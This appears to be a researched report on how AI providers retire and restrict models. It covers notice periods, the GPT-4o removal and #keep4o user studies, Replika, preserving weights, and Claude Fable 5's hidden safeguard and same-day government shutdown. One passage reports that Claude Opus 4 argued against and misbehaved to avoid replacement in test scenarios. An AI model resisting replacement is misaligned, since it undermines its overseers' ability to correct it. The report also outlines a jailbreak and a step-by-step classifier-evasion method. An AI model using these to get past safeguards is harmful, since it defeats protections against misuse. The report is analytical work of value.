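- OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers leaving GPT-4o. It costs less per token, but Digital Matters warns that it reasons by default, which can slow answers, raise the total cost and break older plugins that rely on the model to call other software.
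- Some users of a March 2025 speech model complained that the December 2025 version, its official replacement, did not follow instructions properly. OpenAI then announced on October 1, 2026, that it would shut down the December version as well, so customers who had moved to it in July faced another migration by January.
- Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 on their own examples lose those versions along with the original. OpenAI is also ending its self-service fine-tuning, so they can't simply train a replacement there.

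An application that stops with an error at least alerts its owner. If the clinic's new model accepts every request but its answers direct fewer people to emergency care, the clinic won't notice until someone compares them with the old model's answers or a patient is harmed.

OpenAI has also withdrawn a tool that customers could have used for such comparisons. Its Evals platform became read-only on October 31, 2026, and was due to close on November 30, 11 days before GPT-5 was due to be retired. OpenAI had given almost six months' notice and recommended another product, Promptfoo, but customers had to move their tests at the same time as their applications.

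Even the old model may be a poor basis for comparison. In October 2025, Anthropic warned that deprecated models were "likely to be less reliable than active models", but didn't explain whether it meant more failed requests or worse answers. The December 2026 page omits the warning, but a careful tester would still collect reference answers soon after the announcement and rerun some of the same prompts later.

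#### When the overlap is missing

Of the four, only Azure explicitly commits to an overlap, but the commitment has a gap. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o versions in March 2026, it automatically moved customers on its regional Standard service to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 on that service, and added it in eight regions as part of the upgrade. Customers could try the model on other Azure services first, but customers whose rules required regional Standard could not test it there before the switch.

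Microsoft gives more protection to customers of Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies. It doesn't upgrade them automatically unless the replacement is available in the same region and on the same type of service. If the replacement arrives less than 30 days before the old model's retirement, Microsoft postpones the retirement until customers have had 30 days with both models. Commercial customers get no such extension. Thirty days would be enough for the clinic but not for a study of slow effects.

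All of these commitments apply to models sold to developers. Users of chat apps can get much less notice. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days, with no changes to the API.

### Emergency exceptions

The case for withdrawing a dangerous model quickly is strong. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, and one answer in ten million gives someone real help with building a weapon, it gives ten such answers a day, or about 1,800 over a six-month notice period. Attackers would also learn from a public announcement which model to use and how long it would remain available.

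OpenAI's exception covers "safety or compliance concerns" and Microsoft's covers "compliance or security issues", but neither company's page defines these terms. "Compliance" could refer to a court order that takes effect tomorrow or to a law the provider has known about for two years. Only the first would justify leaving customers without time to prepare.

An undefined exception can make a promised notice period meaningless because outsiders can't tell when a provider is using the exception. OpenAI may have shortened the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for safety or compliance reasons, or it may have missed its own minimum. Without a stated reason, customers can't challenge the decision, and overseers don't learn that there may have been a safety problem to investigate. A provider that wanted to free up computing capacity could also describe an early retirement as a safety measure, since newer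 models are often safer in some respect.

In August 2026, OpenAI still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. It had removed the sentence from its page by November. The promise was vague, but it gave customers grounds to ask why longer notice wasn't possible.

Anthropic states no exceptions to its promised notice period, but Claude Fable 5 still had a same-day shutdown in June 2026. A promise without exceptions is unrealistic because every provider will sometimes have to act immediately. It also leaves customers not knowing what to expect when that happens.

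A narrower exception could keep most of the benefit of acting quickly. The provider could limit it to cases where serious harm or a legal order leaves no time for notice, and publish within a few days which of the two applied. If the details would help attackers, it could send them to an external overseer in confidence. If the overseer found no emergency, the provider would restore the model and start the ordinary notice period. The provider could also consider a smaller step first, such as blocking one kind of request, because a full shutdown can also harm people. The clinic's patients might wait longer for help if its triage assistant stopped working overnight.

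### Keeping the weights after retirement

Once a model is offline, outsiders can't check whether it was as dangerous as the provider believed, or test a complaint about advice it gave a year earlier. Anthropic pledged in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future models that Anthropic doesn't release but uses significantly inside the company.

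Anthropic had several reasons. Users grow attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old ones with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that a gentler form of retirement will make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it considers this speculative.

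Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. Anthropic keeps the transcripts with its own analysis of the deployment. After interviewing Claude Opus 3, it set up a newsletter for the model's essays, which staff review before posting. The analysis would probably interest an auditor more than the interview, but Anthropic has not committed to publishing either.

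Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than running the model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. To answer requests, the provider has to load all the weights into the memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 100 gigabytes, one copy needs at least 20 chips, which have to stay ready even if only a handful of people use the model. Ten old models of this size would occupy at least 200 chips that could be serving a new one. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

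An auditor doesn't need a model to be available to everyone. Anthropic could load an old model for a week, let the auditor run tests, and then free the chips. OpenAI already lets some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so continued access depends partly on money.

An auditor could use the preserved weights to investigate a model years later. If a family blamed the model for encouraging a relative's delusions, the auditor could measure how often it encouraged delusions in similar conversations. The auditor could also run newer tests for dangerous abilities that nobody knew how to detect when the model was in use, or compare the model with its successor after the overlap period had ended.

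The weights alone would not reproduce the product that people used. Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention system prompts, safety filters, routers or server software. Without these, an auditor couldn't recreate the server faults of August 2025, which left the weights unchanged. Even with the whole system, the model could give different answers to the same prompt, and an auditor could tell only from a stored log which one a user received. The auditor would also need evidence, such as a hash recorded at release, that the preserved files were the ones in service.

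Anthropic has not promised outsiders access to the preserved models, although it hopes to make past models public again. For now, an auditor would need Anthropic's permission or a legal power to demand access. Anthropic's commitment to preserve the models also lapses if the company ceases to exist, unless someone else takes over the files.

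## The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT and users attached to a model

Retirement schedules give developers time to test a replacement and adapt their software. Chat app users have no software to adapt, but some rely on a model for company, comfort or help with their writing, and they quickly notice when its manner changes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first without warning and then with 15 days' notice. Much of the research on what such users lose comes from these two removals.

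### Removed, restored and retired

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes that day's release notes, which listed GPT-4o among eight older models that OpenAI was retiring. The change did not affect API customers, but ChatGPT users lost all eight models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent.

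Users began protesting within hours. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back. In an interview with The Verge, which techyes reproduces, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that not keeping GPT-4o available for a while "was a miss" and that people's "level of attachment" to it had been surprising.

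On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that users who wanted the model back had asked for more time to move their work and had liked its warmth. It said that newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that it still had to fix unnecessary refusals and preachy answers. OpenAI did not cite flattery, dependence or safety as reasons in the notice.

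Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to paying users, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher.

Altman had never defined "plenty of notice". Paying users could use both GPT-4o and its successors for 185 days after August 12, but for the first 170 days they had no end date and therefore little reason to prepare.

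### Different notice for the same model

| Users | End of access to GPT-4o | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT users | From August 7, 2025 | None |
| Paying ChatGPT users, after its return | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, in custom GPTs | April 3, 2026 | 64 days from the general announcement |
| API customers using the August or November 2024 snapshot | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

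The third row comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions.

API customers kept GPT-4o for 11 months longer than ChatGPT users, but not the version that ChatGPT users knew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what happened to that version. Developers could reach it through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed the alias on February 17, 2026, four days after the retirement in ChatGPT. By August 2026 OpenAI had still not released a dated snapshot of that version, so anyone who moved to the API after the alias was removed would have found an older model, from November 2024 at the latest.

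Consumers have probably received less notice partly because OpenAI moves everyone in ChatGPT to a new model automatically. The app keeps working, so it is easy to assume that users don't need to do anything. Older models also take up computing capacity and clutter the menu, which OpenAI had wanted to simplify with GPT-5.

Business customers also have more bargaining power. Wu notes that large organisations can protect themselves through contracts, while individuals usually can't. In Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, Turley says that enterprise customers already had some predictability about major changes, and that ChatGPT had grown so large that OpenAI had to offer consumers predictability too. OpenAI has since shown that longer consumer notice is practical by giving 90 days for o3 in May 2026 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

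### What the #keep4o posts show

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first removal through 1,482 English-language posts published on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% expressed both.

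Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned personal complaints into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Grief had no clear link with loss of choice. The link with rights was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these used the language of rights, but there were only 31 of them. An angry writer might use both kinds of language for some other reason, so the study doesn't prove that offering a choice would have prevented the protest.

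Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent.

Almost half of the posts that Wu could interpret made a specific demand:

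| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves | 21% |
| Fair notice, time to move and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve the model or release its weights | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

A post could make several demands. The figures are provisional because Wu had not yet checked the automatic sorting of demands, only that of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts with one human coder. Even so, most of these writers clearly wanted the model back or an explanation more than they wanted notice.

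Neither study can show how common grief or dependence was among GPT-4o's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each. People in distress may also be far more likely to post. If 100 of a model's 10,000 users were distressed by its removal, and 60 of them posted about it along with 2% of the other 9,900, then 23% of the people posting would be distressed, compared with 1% of all users. The posts show what some people lost and what they asked for, but they can't establish whether a writer was clinically dependent or whether GPT-4o had helped or harmed that person.

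### Replika's removal of features in 2023

Research on an earlier case comes closer to measuring harm. Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide, without telling them. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February restore their original companions.

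*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Posts containing phrases that suggested mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The paper found no similar rise in negativity at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update, which makes a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates a less likely explanation.

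The change clearly upset people, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The number of posts quadrupled, so the people writing afterwards may have differed from those writing before. Counting phrases is also a crude measure. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested rated their expected mourning at an average of 50.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 39.0 when the company also offered to let them return to the old version. Among people who imagined an update that changed nothing, the same offer raised expected mourning from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

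The experiment assigned people to scenarios at random, which avoids the problem of self-selected posts, but they were predicting their feelings rather than experiencing a loss. Its results support keeping the old version available. It did not test advance warning, or letting users return to the old version for only two months.

### Time to prepare or more time to depend

People who know a model's last day in advance can save their conversations, try alternatives and say goodbye. One user in Lai's sample regretted not having had that chance. Another, who used GPT-4o in a creative business, called losing it without notice a huge blow. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also judged that the lack of warning made the loss more painful.

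Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) offer some indirect support in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They studied posts about endings in five Reddit communities for people with AI companions, and found more closure among those who had ended the relationship themselves. But people who choose to leave may already have been less attached or more ready to move on, so two weeks' notice might do much less for someone who wants to stay.

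The case against longer notice is that GPT-4o was bad for some of the users who loved it. OpenAI had withdrawn the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, but that August it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reports the argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. If so, longer notice prolongs the dependence and gives campaigners more time to organise against a safer replacement.

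A protest is weak evidence of unhealthy dependence, though, because people also object when a company withdraws an ordinary product they like. Users complained again in November 2026, when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

Withholding notice doesn't prevent campaigns either. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025, and the resulting protest led it to reverse the decision within a day. The January 2026 announcement of the model's retirement led to the heaviest posting in Wu's data, but OpenAI kept to its date. The campaign continued, and in October 2026 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) described a new proposal that OpenAI release the weights as an archive, which wouldn't require it to run the model.

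OpenAI's reversal may have made the final retirement harder to accept, because it showed users that protest could work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed a change was reversible could get stuck trying to undo it. A company that keeps to its announced date may therefore help users more than one that gives more notice but seems willing to reconsider.

#### Whether the replacement was safer

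In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
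| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Overall weighted score | 9.07 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the overall score could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting danger. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional, especially about panic attacks.

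The results support replacing GPT-4o for people in crisis, but they don't show that the newer model was safer in every respect. Keeman and Keeman did not measure flattery. They used the API, so they may not have tested the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. They also compared it with a small model rather than GPT-5.2, the main replacement. An automated judge may also miss the kind of warmth that users valued.

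#### How long to wait

OpenAI waited 170 days between restoring GPT-4o and announcing its retirement, which weakens the argument that dependence on the model was urgent enough to justify a short notice period. Giving 60 days' notice instead of 15 would have added about 4.5 million person-days of use if 100,000 people used the model daily. Nobody has measured how much harm that use would have done or how much distress the extra time to prepare would have prevented. Wu acknowledges that there is little evidence on which arrangements help. A provider could learn more by retiring a model in stages, giving randomly chosen groups 30 or 60 days' notice, and asking both groups about their wellbeing several months later.

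Until someone does this, a month or two with a firm end date seems a reasonable compromise for a model that isn't causing acute harm. The provider could close the old model to new users at the announcement, so that nobody else becomes attached to it, and send risky conversations to a safer model. OpenAI announced such a routing system in September 2025, and Turley later confirmed that it could switch models mid-conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Many #keep4o users objected, so a provider that reroutes conversations during a notice period should explain this in the notice and show each switch in the chat.

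### What to tell people who are attached

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises people who value a particular model's character to try newer models as soon as Anthropic announces a retirement, and to compare the old and new ones on the conversations that matter most to them. They can let the new model search their past chats, or save instructions about the tone they prefer. If they can't describe that tone, they can ask Claude to review conversations they enjoyed and write the instructions for them. Anthropic admits that none of this fully recreates the old model.

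The advice is practical, but it assumes that the user should try to preserve the old relationship. For someone who has become isolated, a convincing copy could prolong the problem. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that relationships with AI companions lack natural endings, and that some users may want theirs to continue while also wanting to avoid the long-term harm. Anthropic's page has no advice for people in distress and doesn't mention turning to other people.

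A notice from Larkfield, the invented company, might read:

> We will remove Lark 2 from the app on May 31 and don't plan to bring it back. Until then, you can switch between Lark 2 and Lark 3 in any chat. Lark 3 agrees with you less often, asks more questions about big decisions and suggests outside help sooner. Some testers found it less warm. In our tests, it was better at noticing a crisis but sometimes gave too much advice about panic attacks. Your old chats will stay in your account, and you can download them. Lark 3 will read them only if you allow it. If you talk to Lark 2 when you are struggling, we encourage you to tell someone you trust about this change before May 31. You can reach a crisis line at any time through the Help button.

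Larkfield would show this to free users and subscribers inside the app on April 1, because people who use a chatbot for companionship may never read a company blog. It would repeat the message a week before the retirement for anyone who missed or ignored the first one.

If a provider offers a model only in its chat app, those two months may also be outsiders' last chance to check whether the replacement responds to suicidal users better or worse.

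## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a hidden restriction and a same-day shutdown

ChatGPT's users knew that GPT-4o was gone, but in June 2026 some users of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 could have received deliberately weakened answers without knowing it, because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction only on page 13 of a 319-page document. The company stopped hiding the restriction within two days of the launch. Two days after that, it cut off every customer in one evening because of a US government order.

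### Weaker answers without a warning

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the public. Both forms have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards because the model is unusually good at hacking and could help people develop biological weapons.

Users can see most of these safeguards at work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When one flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's promise in its launch post that users "will be informed whenever this occurs".

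The launch post left out a fourth safeguard, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with training pipelines or AI chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, with no sign of this visible to the user. Anthropic might alter the prompt, add numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour (steering vectors), or switch in a small set of specially trained weights.

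Press accounts differ on how the restriction worked. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. The original passage ruled that out, and Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still describes the first safeguard as a change to the model's capabilities while it ran. A hidden switch to Opus 4.8 would have been easier to detect, because testers could have compared the answers with those of a model they knew.

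Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large, at roughly 30% of their requests if they sent no more traffic than other customers, or about 3% if they sent ten times as much.

### How researchers found it and why they objected

Reading the whole system card at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours. But specialists were watching the launch closely, and Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. Ready's post *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* helped draw attention to the passage. He argued that a developer who got bad advice could no longer tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction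 had taken effect.

Researchers had the same difficulty with their measurements. Suppose a university tests Fable 5 on 200 tasks in building AI systems, and the unrestricted model would complete 80% of them. If the restriction applies to half the tasks and lowers success on those to 50%, the university will measure 65% and won't know which results to discard. Overseers particularly want to know how much a model can speed up AI research, and the restriction would have led outsiders to underestimate that ability. Anthropic could measure the model without safeguards by testing Mythos 5, but most outsiders had no access to it.

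The usual methods for detecting changes compare a new version with an old one, so they would have been little help with Fable 5, which had the restriction from its first day. The restriction affected 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sending typical requests would have needed about 2,300 of them for an even chance of triggering it once, and would probably not have recognised the weakened answer.

Some researchers therefore avoided the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in AI safety, almost none of whom could work out whether their research would trigger the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field.

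Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. Its apps now pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The API refuses them and gives a reason, though developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces one user's reply that researchers could now filter their results by the model that had answered each prompt. Researchers can therefore tell which Fable 5 results are missing, but they still can't measure how it would have done on the flagged tasks.

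Anthropic recorded the replacement in the system card's changelog on June 11. It also rewrote the original passage, so readers who want the earlier wording have to rely on critics' copies.

The disclosure gave critics the evidence they needed to force a change, but it didn't work as notice to users. Someone who read only the launch post would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would announce every intervention. A sentence in that post would have prevented this misunderstanding. But even users who found page 13 couldn't tell which answers to distrust, and only a message beside each affected answer would have solved that problem.

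### The argument for secrecy

When Anthropic apologised, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to cover more requests and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower, which lets the company launch sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" but stood by the reasoning, and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests.

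Hiding a safeguard does make it harder to evade. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used to get past Anthropic's classifiers. The method changes a prompt step by step and checks each time whether the classifier has flagged it. With a visible safeguard, one attempt is enough to tell. If a hidden safeguard lowered success on a task from 80% to 60%, an attacker would need about 80 attempts at each wording to tell whether it had escaped the restriction, by the standard formula for comparing two rates.

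But an honest researcher would need just as many attempts and would have less reason to make them. Anthropic also loses the complaints that help it correct its classifiers when its safeguards are hidden. After the change, a commenter on the essay reported that Fable 5 had passed Opus 4.8 a request about possible errors in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the message.

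Secrecy may not stop determined competitors either. Another commenter expected China to learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Someone replied that a lab that had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare those answers with. This is probably true of subtle weakening, but competitors could already learn from the system card that the restriction existed.

Anthropic's treatment of biology suggests that it had a better option. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched with a very broad classifier and spent the following weeks teaching it to let harmless requests through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on June 10, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to Opus 4.8. But users could see and report such mistakes, and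 Anthropic didn't have to delay the launch.

It is also hard to see why the safeguard on AI development had to be secret if visible safeguards were acceptable for hacking and biological weapons. Critics suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead over other companies. Anthropic cited the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. These are serious concerns, but they justify a visible refusal equally well.

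If a provider has a good reason to hide which requests it flags, it could confidentially give an external overseer the rules and a log, then tell affected users a week or two later. Attackers would get feedback far more slowly, and researchers could still remove the affected results before publishing.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 (a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials contacted Anthropic the next day.

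| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1:00 p.m. | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| June 12, 9:01 p.m. | Anthropic has announced the shutdown, but Fable 5 still works |
| June 12, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering through the API |
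| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute deadline comes from unnamed sources, and accounts differ on when it began. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relays Axios reporting, puts the call at 1 p.m., so the deadline would have passed at 2:30. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), counts the 90 minutes from the directive instead. That doesn't fit Willison's record in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). His script called the model about once a minute and kept getting answers for more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

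The directive used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

The government's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Freifeld, who reported on a copy for Reuters. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since the letter could cite a risk without explaining what in Fable 5 had created it. The government had given Anthropic only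 verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Anthropic complied but objected. It described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that because no known safeguard resists every jailbreak, recalling models on these grounds would stop all companies from launching new ones. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law.

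Anthropic published more evidence on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

An administration official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. If the jailbreak had given everyone the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, waiting even a week would have been reckless. But officials could have asked whether models already on sale did the same thing, and Anthropic had made a first such comparison by that evening.

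Most of the evidence that the jailbreak was minor comes from Anthropic, and independent researchers couldn't check it on Fable 5 while the model was offline. The directive also covered foreign testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, which had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Lawyers questioned whether the government had the power to do this. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A successful court challenge might have helped later customers, but it would have come too late for customers whose software stopped working that night.

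### What customers lost and what they could still use

Anthropic promises 60 days' notice for retirements, but customers who read its statement as soon as it appeared had between one and four and a half hours before Fable 5 stopped working. In Berlin, it was almost 4 a.m. on a Saturday. After the shutdown, programs that called the model received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, but the API didn't switch them automatically. All of Anthropic's other models remained available.

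Little public evidence shows how much damage the suspension did. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned that companies might face interruptions and should look for every tool that called the models. Spencer Fane noted that the suspension lasted 18 days, longer than the short outages for which contracts usually provide credits but shorter than those that might let a customer terminate the contract. Neither firm described a particular customer's losses.

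The timing probably limited the harm, because Fable 5 had been out for three days and the hypothetical clinic would have just finished setting up its access. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have been much more disruptive.

How much customers lost by moving to Opus 4.8 depended on their work. The *System Card* gives these scores:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
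|---|---|---|
| Hard changes to open-source software (FrontierCode Diamond) | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80% | 69.2% |
| Coding tasks at the command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The gap on Terminal-Bench is small partly because Fable 5's safeguards had already routed about a fifth of the attempts to Opus 4.8. For the hardest programming, Opus 4.8, the substitute, was less than half as good as Fable 5. It had also apparently come out only on May 28, so some customers would not have finished testing it either.

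Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a different system layer, which included a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic announced this one day before the model came back. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait a little longer, and that some users soon complained of worse performance. The new classifier could explain some of these complaints, because it sends more requests to Opus 4.8, but they don't prove that the model itself had changed.

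The shutdown could also happen again. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Preparing a fallback

A government order can override any notice period a provider has promised, so customers who depend on a model need a second one they have already tested. If the clinic had depended on Fable 5 and started testing a replacement on June 12, its 18 days of checks would have ended on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls. With a tested fallback, it could have switched on the morning of June 13.

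Another model from the same provider is the easiest fallback. It was enough in June, but it would fail if an order or outage affected the whole company. A model from another developer gives more protection, though not if a government restricts several companies at once. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the US government's request. An open-weight model on the clinic's own computers would keep running in all these cases, but the clinic would have to maintain it and might get worse answers.

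Before an emergency, the clinic should also check whether customer commitments, data-handling rules or industry regulations require a review before it switches models, as Greenberg Traurig advises companies to do. The clinic's software has to recognise both the error for a missing model and a refused request, and staff need to see which model is answering. Whenever either model changes, the clinic should rerun at least its 120 past emergencies through the fallback, because a test from six months earlier may have been run on a version that no longer exists.

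Contracts can give customers some extra warning. Spencer Fane suggests asking providers to declare that their models face no pending or threatened export controls, and to promise to notify customers promptly if the government begins such an action. On June 12, that promise would have applied from 5:21 p.m. at the latest, more than four and a half hours before Fable 5 stopped working. A clause that also required notice of threats could have alerted customers soon after the 1 p.m. call, almost nine hours before the shutdown.

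## The United States' 30-day window for government testing

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the US government forced Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a formal way for the government to examine such models in advance. The order invites AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before outside partners get them. It built on testing agreements that the Commerce Department had been signing with AI companies since 2024.

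### Testing by agreement

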